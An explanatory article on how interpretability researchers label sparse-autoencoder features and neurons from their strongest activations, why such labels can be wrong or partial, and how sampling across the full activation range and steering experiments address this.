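# What a Feature's Strongest Activations Leave Out: Interpreting and Steering over the Full Activation Range

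## What is a feature, and how is it labelled from its strongest activations?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and ends with a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers pick out components of those lists, work out what kind of input each one responds to, and give it a short label such as "Arabic script" or "errors in code". They usually base the label on the handful of inputs that gave the component its highest values. Often they never look at the many other inputs that gave it middling or low values.

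### Neurons, and why they are hard to name

The numbers at each layer of a network form a vector, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for layers where the architecture makes single coordinates special, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. In an image network, a neuron is a channel. The network applies the same detector at every position in the picture, so one neuron produces a map of values. A neuron's activation is the number it takes on a given input.

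Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), researchers had GPT-4 label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of those neurons, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, so the neurons are probably somewhat easier to explain than this count suggests.

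The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space, nearly at right angles to the others. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, they interfere, so when one concept is present, other directions appear faintly active too. Elhage and colleagues argue that this interference is tolerable when concepts are rare, because few of them are present at once.

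A neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a toy case. The case has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, A, B, C and D, each of which predicts its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two concepts, because its loss is lower.

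### Rewriting activations as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, though some papers call it a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder computes one number per feature:

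$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$$

In the first equation the encoder compares $\mathbf{x}$ with a learned pattern $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i$ and adds an offset, and the ReLU function turns any negative result into zero. In the second, each feature contributes its own direction $\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$, scaled by its activation. Training minimises the average of

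$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i\|$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features. The penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time. In the Claude SAEs, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Whatever lies in the remainder has no feature at all.

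A feature's activation is how much of direction $i$ the decoder adds to rebuild the model's state at that token, so doubling the activation doubles the contribution. What the activation means in terms of the text is an empirical question. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat it as a measure of how strongly the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues also consider that it could reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. Raw values are hard to compare between features, so they state their interventions as multiples of a feature's highest recorded activation.

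### The labelling procedure

To label features, researchers first run the model over a large body of text and record every feature's activation at every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens, split into 256-token stretches. That was too little text for some features. In a 131,000-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the features in an average layer fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired.

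Researchers next sort the inputs by how strongly they activate each feature and keep the highest, called the top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with examples from the top 20. A person or a language model reads the examples, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a phrase that describes what they have in common. Kim and colleagues put the usual size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, while researchers working by hand typically inspect about a hundred. Researchers therefore use automated interpretation, in which one language model writes the labels and another scores them.

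A label's score depends on how well the second model, given only the label, predicts the feature's activations on further inputs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four such scores. In simulation, the model predicts the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In detection, it tries to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it tries to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. Purity measures whether high activations belong to the named concept alone. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses a version of detection with 14 passages per feature: ten random ones, two with the highest activations, and two drawn with probability proportional to activation.

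Detection is a yes-or-no test, so a label can score perfectly without any information about what separates a strong activation from a weak one. Paulo and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that a feature is off nearly everywhere, so guessing zero when it is off and the average when it is on would already capture most of its variance. That is a fair argument about variance, but it leaves open what different activation levels mean. The scores are also noisy. On the small model Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues traced 59% of the variance in simulation scores to the random draw of examples. The ten best-scoring features from one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another.

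Labelling neurons from their strongest activations is older than SAEs, and the well-known methods do it with a fixed cut-off. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labelled neurons in image networks. For each neuron it set a threshold $T_k$ such that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$ over all positions in all images, which keeps the top 0.5% of activations and treats the rest as off. It then compared the remaining image regions with regions that people had outlined and named, and gave the neuron the name with the greatest overlap, provided that the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area. The check on the labels also used only strong activations, since human raters judged each label against the neuron's 15 most strongly activating regions. Among neurons in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of these labels, compared with 91% of labels written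 by humans.

MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), describes image neurons in free text, using the 15 images that activate each neuron most strongly. Within those images, it marks only the regions where activation exceeds the neuron's 0.99 quantile. The MILAN researchers acknowledge that these regions do not completely characterise what a neuron does in the network, but they used them because earlier work had got useful results from such regions.

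Activation maximisation drops the dataset altogether and builds the strongest possible input from scratch. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others and write it as

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} a(\mathbf{x})$$

where here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input image and $a$ the neuron's activation. The method starts from a random image, computes how a change in each pixel would alter the activation, takes a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Left unconstrained, the search often ends in high-frequency noise that looks like nothing to a person, so researchers subtract a penalty for unnatural images. Nguyen and colleagues trace the thinking back to neuroscience, where Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images in the 1950s and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at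 certain angles.

Reading the top of a ranked list prevailed largely because it is simple and people can understand the results. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, call it perhaps the simplest way to use a dataset to study a neuron. They cite a finding that natural examples can help people predict a neuron's responses better than synthesised images do. The method is also cheap. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later quote $200 per million features.

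For their 200 dollars, Paulo and colleagues show the labelling model 40 examples from across the activation distribution, so price is not a reason to use only the strongest ones. Selecting the strongest examples mostly saves the reader effort, because they tend to resemble one another and make a concise label easy to find, though that label is sometimes wrong or partial. Templeton and colleagues publish random samples from lower activation levels alongside the strongest examples.

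Which activations count as strongest also depends on the dataset. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to label features. Another model writes texts to fit each candidate label, and the training rewards the label whose texts activate the feature most strongly. One feature had a recorded maximum of 80.589, but a text written to fit a label about references to the Dart programming language activated it at 135.54.

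### Ablation, clamping and steering

Top-activating examples show what accompanies a high activation. To learn what a unit contributes to the model's output, researchers have to change the unit's activation and see how the output changes.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. Bricken and colleagues did this with an SAE feature for Arabic script in a one-layer model. They ran the model on a text up to the feature's layer, decomposed the activations into features, subtracted that one feature and ran the rest of the model as normal. Predictions of Arabic characters got worse, and in one example the prediction of a full stop got better. The size of an ablation depends on the text, because the method removes more where the feature is more active and nothing where it is off.

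Clamping holds a feature at a value the researcher picks. Templeton and colleagues split the model's activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, replace one feature's value in the reconstruction with a constant $c$, and add the error back unchanged. The net effect is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$$

at every token, and $c = 0$ gives ablation. When they clamped a feature for errors in code to a large positive value, the model produced an error message for a program without a bug. Clamped to a large negative value on a program that did have a bug, the same feature led the model to predict the output of the correct program. The encoder never produces negative values, so the second experiment put the feature in a state that no text could.

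Steering means pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction to change its behaviour. One form is clamping, and the other is addition, $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The direction $\mathbf{v}$ can be an SAE feature or a steering vector, which researchers compute by subtracting the average activations on texts without a property from the average on texts with it. The two kinds of direction can behave differently. Templeton and colleagues built steering vectors from one or a few examples for seven concepts on which feature steering had worked. Two vectors did about as well as the features, and five gave no useful steering. Templeton and colleagues add that vectors built from more examples might do as well as the features or better.

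### Two curves

Labelling and steering address separate questions about the same feature, and each question has a curve for its answer. The input-side curve gives the concepts present at each activation level. For a concept $C$ and a level $a$ it is

$$P(C \text{ present} \mid f_i(\mathbf{x}) = a)$$

which one estimates by collecting inputs at that level and counting. The output-side curve gives what the model does at each level. One sets the feature to $c$, measures some behaviour, such as the probability of a certain word or the share of answers on a certain topic, and repeats for other values of $c$. The input side runs from zero to the highest activation that any input produces. The output side has no such limits, since a researcher can clamp a feature below zero or far above its maximum.

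The SAE equations don't force the curves to agree. The encoder pattern $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i$ determines when a feature is active, while the decoder direction $\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$ and the later layers' processing of it determine the effect. SAE training doesn't use the model's output. Bricken and colleagues therefore list an account of when a feature is active and an account of its downstream effects as two requirements, and ask that the second be consistent with the first. OpenAI's researchers made the same distinction for neurons. A neuron that activates on full stops might cue a capital letter or help count sentences, and their labels could not show which. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it fit no simple description.

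For example, suppose a feature is active on 50,000 tokens of a dataset, with a maximum activation of 10, and that we have measured both curves.

| Level | Input side: texts that activate the feature at this level | Output side: behaviour with the feature clamped to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% mention a lighthouse; the rest are a jumble | No visible change |
| 3 | 20% mention a lighthouse; many concern ships | Slightly more cautious wording |
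| 6 | 55% mention a lighthouse; most others concern buoys and alarms | Answers include safety warnings |
| 10 | All mention a lighthouse | Answers consist mostly of warnings |
| 30 | No text reaches this level | The model repeats one word |

A labeller following the usual procedure sees the top 20 examples, all with activations at or just below 10, and writes "lighthouses". The label is correct for those 20 tokens, but they are only 0.04% of the tokens on which the feature is active. They provide one point at the far end of the input-side curve. The output-side curve is still unmeasured, because nobody has changed the feature's activation and observed how the model responds.

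A second feature with the same top 20 examples would get the same label as the first, even if only the second responded to lighthouses at every activation level and made the model write about lighthouses when clamped.

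## Why can the strongest examples give a wrong or partial label?

A feature's strongest examples may differ in kind from the texts that activate it at ordinary levels, so a labeller who reads only the strongest examples may generalise wrongly. A second concept may activate the feature often, but never strongly enough to appear among these examples. The strongest examples also depend on the dataset, so another dataset might suggest another label. Researchers who then test the label with strong examples will probably miss all of these mistakes.

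### A worked example

Suppose an SAE feature fires on 10,000 tokens of a dataset, and people have checked each of those tokens for a concept A.

| Level | Tokens | Mean activation | Share with A | Tokens with A | Total activation | Activation on tokens with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 9 | 98% | 196 | 1,800 | 1,764 |
| Middling | 1,800 | 5 | 50% | 900 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Weak | 8,000 | 1 | 10% | 800 | 8,000 | 800 |
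| All | 10,000 | 1.88 | 19% | 1,896 | 18,800 | 7,064 |

The last column assumes that, within a level, tokens with and without A have the same average activation. The numbers are invented, but researchers have measured that in real SAE features, too, the named concept becomes rarer as activation falls.

A labeller who sees 20 of the strong examples will find A in 19.6 of them on average, and has about a 67% chance ($0.98^{20}$) of finding it in all 20. "A" is the obvious label, and a more careful labeller would choose it too. But A is present in only 1,896 of the 10,000 firings (19%), and those firings account for 7,064 of the 18,800 units of activation (38%).

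The two shares differ because the first counts every firing equally, while the second counts a firing at 9 nine times as heavily as a firing at 1. A is commonest among the strong firings, so its tokens have an average activation of 3.73, about twice the overall average of 1.88. That doubles its share:

$$\frac{1{,}896}{10{,}000} \times \frac{3.73}{1.88} \approx 0.38$$

Which share matters depends on the question. The 19% is the feature's specificity for A, so someone who guesses that the text concerns A whenever the feature fires will be right about one time in five. The 38% is more relevant to the model's internal state, since the decoder adds the feature's direction in proportion to its activation. By either measure, most of the feature's activity occurs without A. The 200 strong firings behind the label make up 2% of the firings and just under 10% of the activation.

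### Extremes and the rest of the range

If we know only where a function is highest, we know very little about its other values. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about this for units in image networks. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from images to activations. They consider a user who knows the images with the highest and lowest activations, and both values, and wants to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

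A user who guesses the midpoint between the unit's minimum and maximum will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit $f$ and any prediction method, there is another unit $f'$ with the same extremes on which the method is wrong by at least half the range for some image. The user can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks in general, and it still holds if the user knows that the function is convex.

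The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that a unit's strongest inputs aren't guaranteed to represent the rest, but training might still produce units whose strongest inputs are fairly representative. Only measurement can determine whether it does.

Geirhos and colleagues also built units that mislead activation maximisation. They inserted a small circuit into the image classifier Inception-V1 to detect whether an image is a photograph or a synthetic image of the kind that activation maximisation produces. The new unit copies an existing unit that responds to feathers when the image is a photograph, and one that responds to doughnuts when it is synthetic. A researcher who visualises the new unit sees a doughnut, although the unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. When they rewired the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

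The researchers also checked an unmodified Inception-V1, because nobody would expect such a circuit to arise by accident. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the overlap was only about as large as the overlap between photographs of cats and photographs of unrelated things.

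This problem mainly affects synthesised images. Labelling pipelines for language models mostly use real text, so their top examples are usually inputs the model could receive. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that an adversary can manipulate natural examples too. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and the same advice applies to top examples.

### Concepts that never reach the top

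In the worked example, 900 of the middling firings occur without A. Suppose all 900 concern a concept B, which never activates the feature at the strong level. B is then as common as A in the middle of the range. It accounts for 4,500 units of activation, or 24% of the total, which is more than twice what A contributes at the strong level. A labeller working down the ranked list would read 200 examples before reaching the first one about B.

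Showing the labeller a few more top examples would help only slightly. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FADE*, a framework for evaluating labels, using SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote labels from 5, 15 or 50 strongly activating samples per feature. Average purity, which penalises strong activations on other concepts, rose from 0.67 to 0.69 to 0.71. For neurons in the same model, it rose from 0.59 to 0.62.

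Sometimes several concepts produce some of a feature's strongest activations, but the method still finds only one of them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied this in image networks in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. The output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond to both rows of fruit and shopfronts in a car park. Activation maximisation usually produced the same image from different random starting points, and that image could mix several kinds of scene.

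To address this, they first sorted the images that belonged to a neuron's class. They described each image by the activations of a late layer and grouped similar images into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started a separate maximisation from each average. This produced up to ten different pictures for a single neuron, such as a cinema seen from outside at night and the rows of seats inside it. Neurons in later layers had more facets than neurons in earlier ones.

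Neurons in the middle of the network have no class of their own. For these neurons, the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated each one most strongly were clustered. Clustering can separate the concepts within that 2%, but it can't find a concept that activates the neuron only moderately, because images of that concept are not among the 1,000. What neurons respond to at those lower levels has to be measured separately.

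### Dependence on the dataset

The best-known warning about top examples comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from different datasets by how strongly they activated the same neuron. The top sentences within each dataset shared a clear theme, but the theme differed between datasets. Anyone who had used a single dataset would have found a simple label and seen no sign that anything was wrong.

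The same effect appeared for other directions in BERT's activation space, including random ones, which we have no reason to think are meaningful. Part of the explanation is geometric. If sentences with similar meanings lie close together in the space, the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to resemble one another. The other part is that commonly used text collections each cover only a small share of possible English sentences, so each has its own cluster furthest out in a given direction. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents one concept, because a meaningless direction can produce a coherent list too.

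A natural remedy is to use a more varied dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues for this in its study of neurons that promote one particular next token. It took its top examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and each neuron's list included examples from at least two collections. A pattern that holds across collections is more convincing than one found in a single collection. But the paper acknowledges that if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text, the top of its list will still come only from that kind. It leaves activations below the maximum to future work.

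SAE features should be less affected than random directions, because training selects them for being useful in rebuilding the model's activations. But their top examples still come only from the dataset. Van der Ben and colleagues compared labels across four text collections. To get about 250 active features per condition, they sampled 300 features from an SAE for Pythia-160M but 2,000 from one for the larger Apertus-8B. They aimed to use the ten strongest sentences per feature but required only one, so some labels could rest on fewer than ten. If a feature is active on fewer than ten sentences, its "strongest" examples are all of its examples in that collection, and a different collection might have none.

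### Testing a label only where it was made

To expose these mistakes, a test would have to measure both specificity over the whole activation range and sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the named concept is present. Rating a label against top examples measures only specificity at the top of the range.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires for dogs and cats. The images that activate it most strongly all show pets, which are also animals, so the labels "pet" and "animal" both get perfect scores on those images, even though the neuron doesn't fire for bears or flamingos.

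OpenAI's test of its GPT-4 labels looked more demanding, because it mixed strong examples with random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked how reliable the resulting scores were. They took 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8, about the top 0.6% of all labels. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label.

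The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the tokens that activated them fitted the labels. (Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, respectively, but in the terms used here they are sensitivity and specificity.) A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure across these labels, so it gave no useful indication of which were better.

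Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. That is a hard test for labels that GPT-4 wrote to describe strong activations, and some of the failures must come from weak activations that have little effect. But a user who reads "days of the week" can't tell that the label covers only strong activations.

Huang and colleagues use an example to explain how a label can score above 0.8 and still do so badly. A neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong half the time. OpenAI's score used ten texts per neuron, five that strongly activate it and five random ones, so the error shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 10,000 does, that will happen in about one test in 2,000.

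Oikarinen, Yan and Weng later showed that the weakness is general. They paired neurons and other units in image and language models with suitable concepts, then made each concept too broad by marking random extra inputs as containing it, doubling the number of marked inputs. This should lower any sound score of how well the concept fits the unit. Correlation computed over a uniform sample of inputs fell for 99.9% of units, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the strongest 0.2% of inputs. A score based on strong inputs alone never fell. They say that this explains Huang's result.

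Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation with the value it takes on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now answer 2001. They never found a task where changing a single neuron changed the answer this way, so they swapped groups of neurons. Groups chosen by GPT-4's labels did no better than random groups on most tasks, and the one exception was labels about numbers. Groups chosen by measuring which neurons were active on the concept and inactive otherwise did far better, so the neurons did contain the information, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

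Those labels are several years old, and both the labelling models and the units they label have since changed. Puri and colleagues found the same problem in newer labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by a model whose training rewarded high simulation scores. Many neurons with high scores still had low purity, and the 10% with the best scores had slightly lower purity than the average neuron.

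SAE features had higher purity than neurons, but their labels were often too imprecise. One Gemma 2 feature responds to "under someone's belt", as in "experience under her belt", but its label was just "belt". Texts that a language model wrote to fit such labels often failed to activate the features strongly. Puri and colleagues also scaled each unit up and down and scored the largest resulting increase in text about the named concept, from 0 for no increase to 1 for every continuation. Scores averaged about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for SAE features, so the link between label and effect was stronger for SAE features but still weak.

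There is some direct evidence that labels perform better when researchers fit them to the whole activation range. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid people to judge labels for 200 neurons in two image networks, using images from across the activation range as well as those that activated the neurons most strongly. Checking one label against every image in the dataset would have cost about $600, which helps explain why earlier studies used only the most strongly activating images. The researchers reduced the cost to 72 cents by choosing 90 informative images per neuron.

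Linear Explanations performed best of the five labelling methods compared, and it is the only one that fits its labels to the full range of activations. Its labels had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activations, against 0.16 for the runner-up and about 0.12 for the other three. Two of those three use large language models to write labels from strong examples.

Oikarinen and colleagues think the range is the likely reason, but the methods differ in other ways, including the source of their vocabulary. A correlation of 0.19 is low even allowing for careless raters, so a single short phrase evidently captures little of what these neurons do. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language models working from top examples to do better on SAE features, which are less polysemantic.

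### Similar texts that leave a feature silent

Even an accurate description of the top examples doesn't show how often the feature fails to fire on similar texts. A feature might fire on only some requests for harmful advice, but a list of the texts on which it fired would look the same as if it fired on all such requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without labels, so that a bad label could not be mistaken for a bad feature. For each SAE feature, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 short extracts that activated it. They took the ten strongest and drew the other five at random, favoring higher activations. They then gave the extracts to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity was the fraction of the new texts that activated it. In early trials they had also included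 a label in the prompt, but the new texts then activated the feature less often, apparently because the labels were too general.

Their most detailed results concern an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features, 2,061 passed their filters, and most of those had high sensitivity. But some had low sensitivity even though they scored well on automated interpretation, the usual standard. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

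Most of the texts GPT-4.1-mini wrote that failed to activate a feature still seem to be good imitations of the real examples. Human judges compared 62 of these texts with real examples from the feature's list, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated.

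The failures are real but uncommon, affecting 6% of the well-scored features. That figure may be too low for SAE features in general. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to yield 15 extracts, and features that stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short, which left common features that don't need much context. The researchers also recorded only whether a feature fired, not how strongly, so a text that produced a faint activation counted as a success.

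Sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from averages of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs followed the same trend. One known cause is feature absorption. Training penalises every active feature, so a general feature for mathematics may stay off whenever a narrower feature for algebra is on. The general feature's top examples would still suggest the label "mathematics", with no sign that algebra is missing.

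### What broader sampling repairs

Much of this criticism applies to a procedure that careful researchers have already changed. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B scored significantly better when the labelling model received examples from the whole distribution of activations, or a fixed number from each quantile, than when it received only the strongest examples.

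*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the approaches. For each feature, the labelling model receives up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. The test uses up to 50 examples that activate the feature, drawn from across the same quarters, and 50 that don't, all from separate articles.

On the feature in the worked example, a labeller following that recipe would see 30 texts and find A in about 14 of them, so they wouldn't call it simply an "A" feature. They would probably find concept B too, since three or four of the texts would activate the feature moderately. Broader sampling therefore addresses the two problems that come from looking at only one part of the range, an unrepresentative top and a second concept further down. If the test examples also cover the range, a label can't pass by fitting only the strongest cases.

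The top examples are still useful in such a mixture. A purely random sample of 40 firings from the same feature would have a 45% chance of including no strong example, and without one the labeller could miss the only activation level at which the feature is nearly specific to A.

Another problem is that all the examples come from the same dataset, so a concept missing from it will not appear at any activation level. The labelling model also has to summarise what it found in one sentence, and a sentence that covers 14 texts about A and 16 about other things may be accurate but too vague to use. Nor do the examples show the feature's sensitivity, which is how often it fires on texts that contain the concept, because the labeller only sees texts on which the feature fired, strongly or weakly. Adding random texts on which the feature doesn't fire rarely helps, since few of them contain the concept.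 *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* partly addresses this with harder negatives, which are texts where the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar decoder direction does. A label that is slightly too broad will often fit those texts, so the test can catch it.

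## What do single neurons respond to below their highest activations?

A labeller can split a neuron's activation range into intervals and label each one separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) did this for neurons in image networks and found that the weakest activations mostly had no specific content. Middling activations often did, but that content was only sometimes related to the neuron's top label. Later studies used the lower activations to find a classifier's hidden biases and to remove a concept from a language model with fewer side effects.

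### Five labels per neuron

The method extends Network Dissection, which matches a single concept to the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations. Mu and Andreas had already replaced single concepts with short logical formulas that join concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT. La Rosa and colleagues used these formulas without the 0.5% cut-off. For each neuron, they collected all its nonzero activations on a dataset and divided them into five ranges with k-means clustering, which groups nearby numbers. They then searched for the three-concept formula that best fitted each range.

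The measure of fit is an overlap score. For a formula $L$ and a range from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ it is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(L,\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac{\sum_{x}\left|M_{[\tau_1,\tau_2]}(x)\cap S(x,L)\right|}{\sum_{x}\left|M_{[\tau_1,\tau_2]}(x)\cup S(x,L)\right|}$$

Here $M_{[\tau_1,\tau_2]}(x)$ is the set of positions in image $x$ where the activation lies in the range, and $S(x,L)$ is the set of positions where the formula holds, according to the human annotations. The score is 1 if the two sets always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A position where the formula holds lowers the score equally whether the activation there is above or below the range. A concept that activates a neuron at many different levels will therefore score poorly at each level.

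Five searches per neuron would have been too slow with the older method, which calculated the exact overlap of about 39,700 candidate formulas and took more than an hour. La Rosa and colleagues first calculated an upper limit on each candidate's score from quicker measurements, such as the area of each concept, and skipped the candidates that could not have the highest score. That left 129 exact calculations on average and took less than two minutes.

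The main results are for the last layer of ResNet18, an image network trained to recognise scenes, using annotated photographs from the ADE20K dataset.

| Activation range | Average overlap score | Share of the range's positions where the formula holds | Neurons with an "unspecialised" range here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
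| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

Most formulas for the weakest range of activations were lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recurred across neurons. These formulas appear to describe their range better than the formulas for stronger activations do, but La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula in every range when they ran the method on untrained networks, which have not learned to respond to any concept. The search returns these default labels when activations are unrelated to the annotated concepts, and they call a range with such a label unspecialised.

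Default labels do so well because of how the overlap score is calculated. Suppose a range covers 40% of all positions, a formula holds at 50% of them, and the two are unrelated. They coincide at 20% of positions by chance and together cover 70%, so the score is 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. If the range covered only 1% of positions, the same formula would score 0.005/0.505, or about 0.01. A score of 0.27 for weak activations, which are common, can therefore be due to chance alone, while a score of 0.09 for strong activations, which are rare, probably isn't. La Rosa and colleagues warn against relying on the overlap score alone and propose several additional measures.

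Whether a range counts as "unspecialised" also depends on which concepts the annotators labelled. The term means that no combination of those concepts matched the range better than a list of colours did. At weak activations, the neuron could still be responding to a texture or an angle that nobody had outlined in the photographs.

The unspecialised ranges lie near zero, which isn't always the lowest possible activation. In ResNet18, a ReLU function removes negative values, so the weakest activations are the ones closest to zero. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer of DenseNet161 that lacks a ReLU, where activations can be strongly negative. In that layer, the unspecialised share was 5%, 60%, 95%, 30% and 5%, from the lowest range to the highest. The most negative activations had specific content about as often as the most positive ones, but a list of top-activating examples omits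 all the negative ones.

The ResNet18 labels often became more specific as activation rose above the unspecialised ranges, a pattern that La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialisation. Lower ranges matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ranges matched particular objects. Neuron 455, for instance, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Lower activations also tended to surround the object that produced the highest ones.

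Some of that spatial pattern may be an artefact. A network's activation map is coarser than the image, so researchers have to enlarge it before comparing it with the annotations. If the enlargement blends neighbouring values, it puts a ring of moderate activations around every peak. A neuron that responded only to cars would then seem to respond moderately to road.

The results don't depend heavily on using five ranges. With 10 or 15 ranges, the scores dropped slightly, and fewer than about 30% of the labels were new. Scores were also broadly similar for three other image networks and with a second set of annotations. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the middle ranges, some of the network's predictions changed, so activations in those ranges do affect its output.

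### From 31% polysemantic to 85%

Mu and Andreas judged 31% of neurons to be polysemantic from the labels for their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full activation range. Comparing these figures doesn't establish that top examples hide more than half of all polysemantic neurons.

A neuron passed the new test only if all five of its labels were related, whereas the old test had looked at one label. More labels give more chances to find a mismatch. Suppose that each range had the same 31% chance of a polysemantic label, independently of the others. The share of neurons with at least one such label would be

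$$1-(1-0.31)^5\approx 0.84$$

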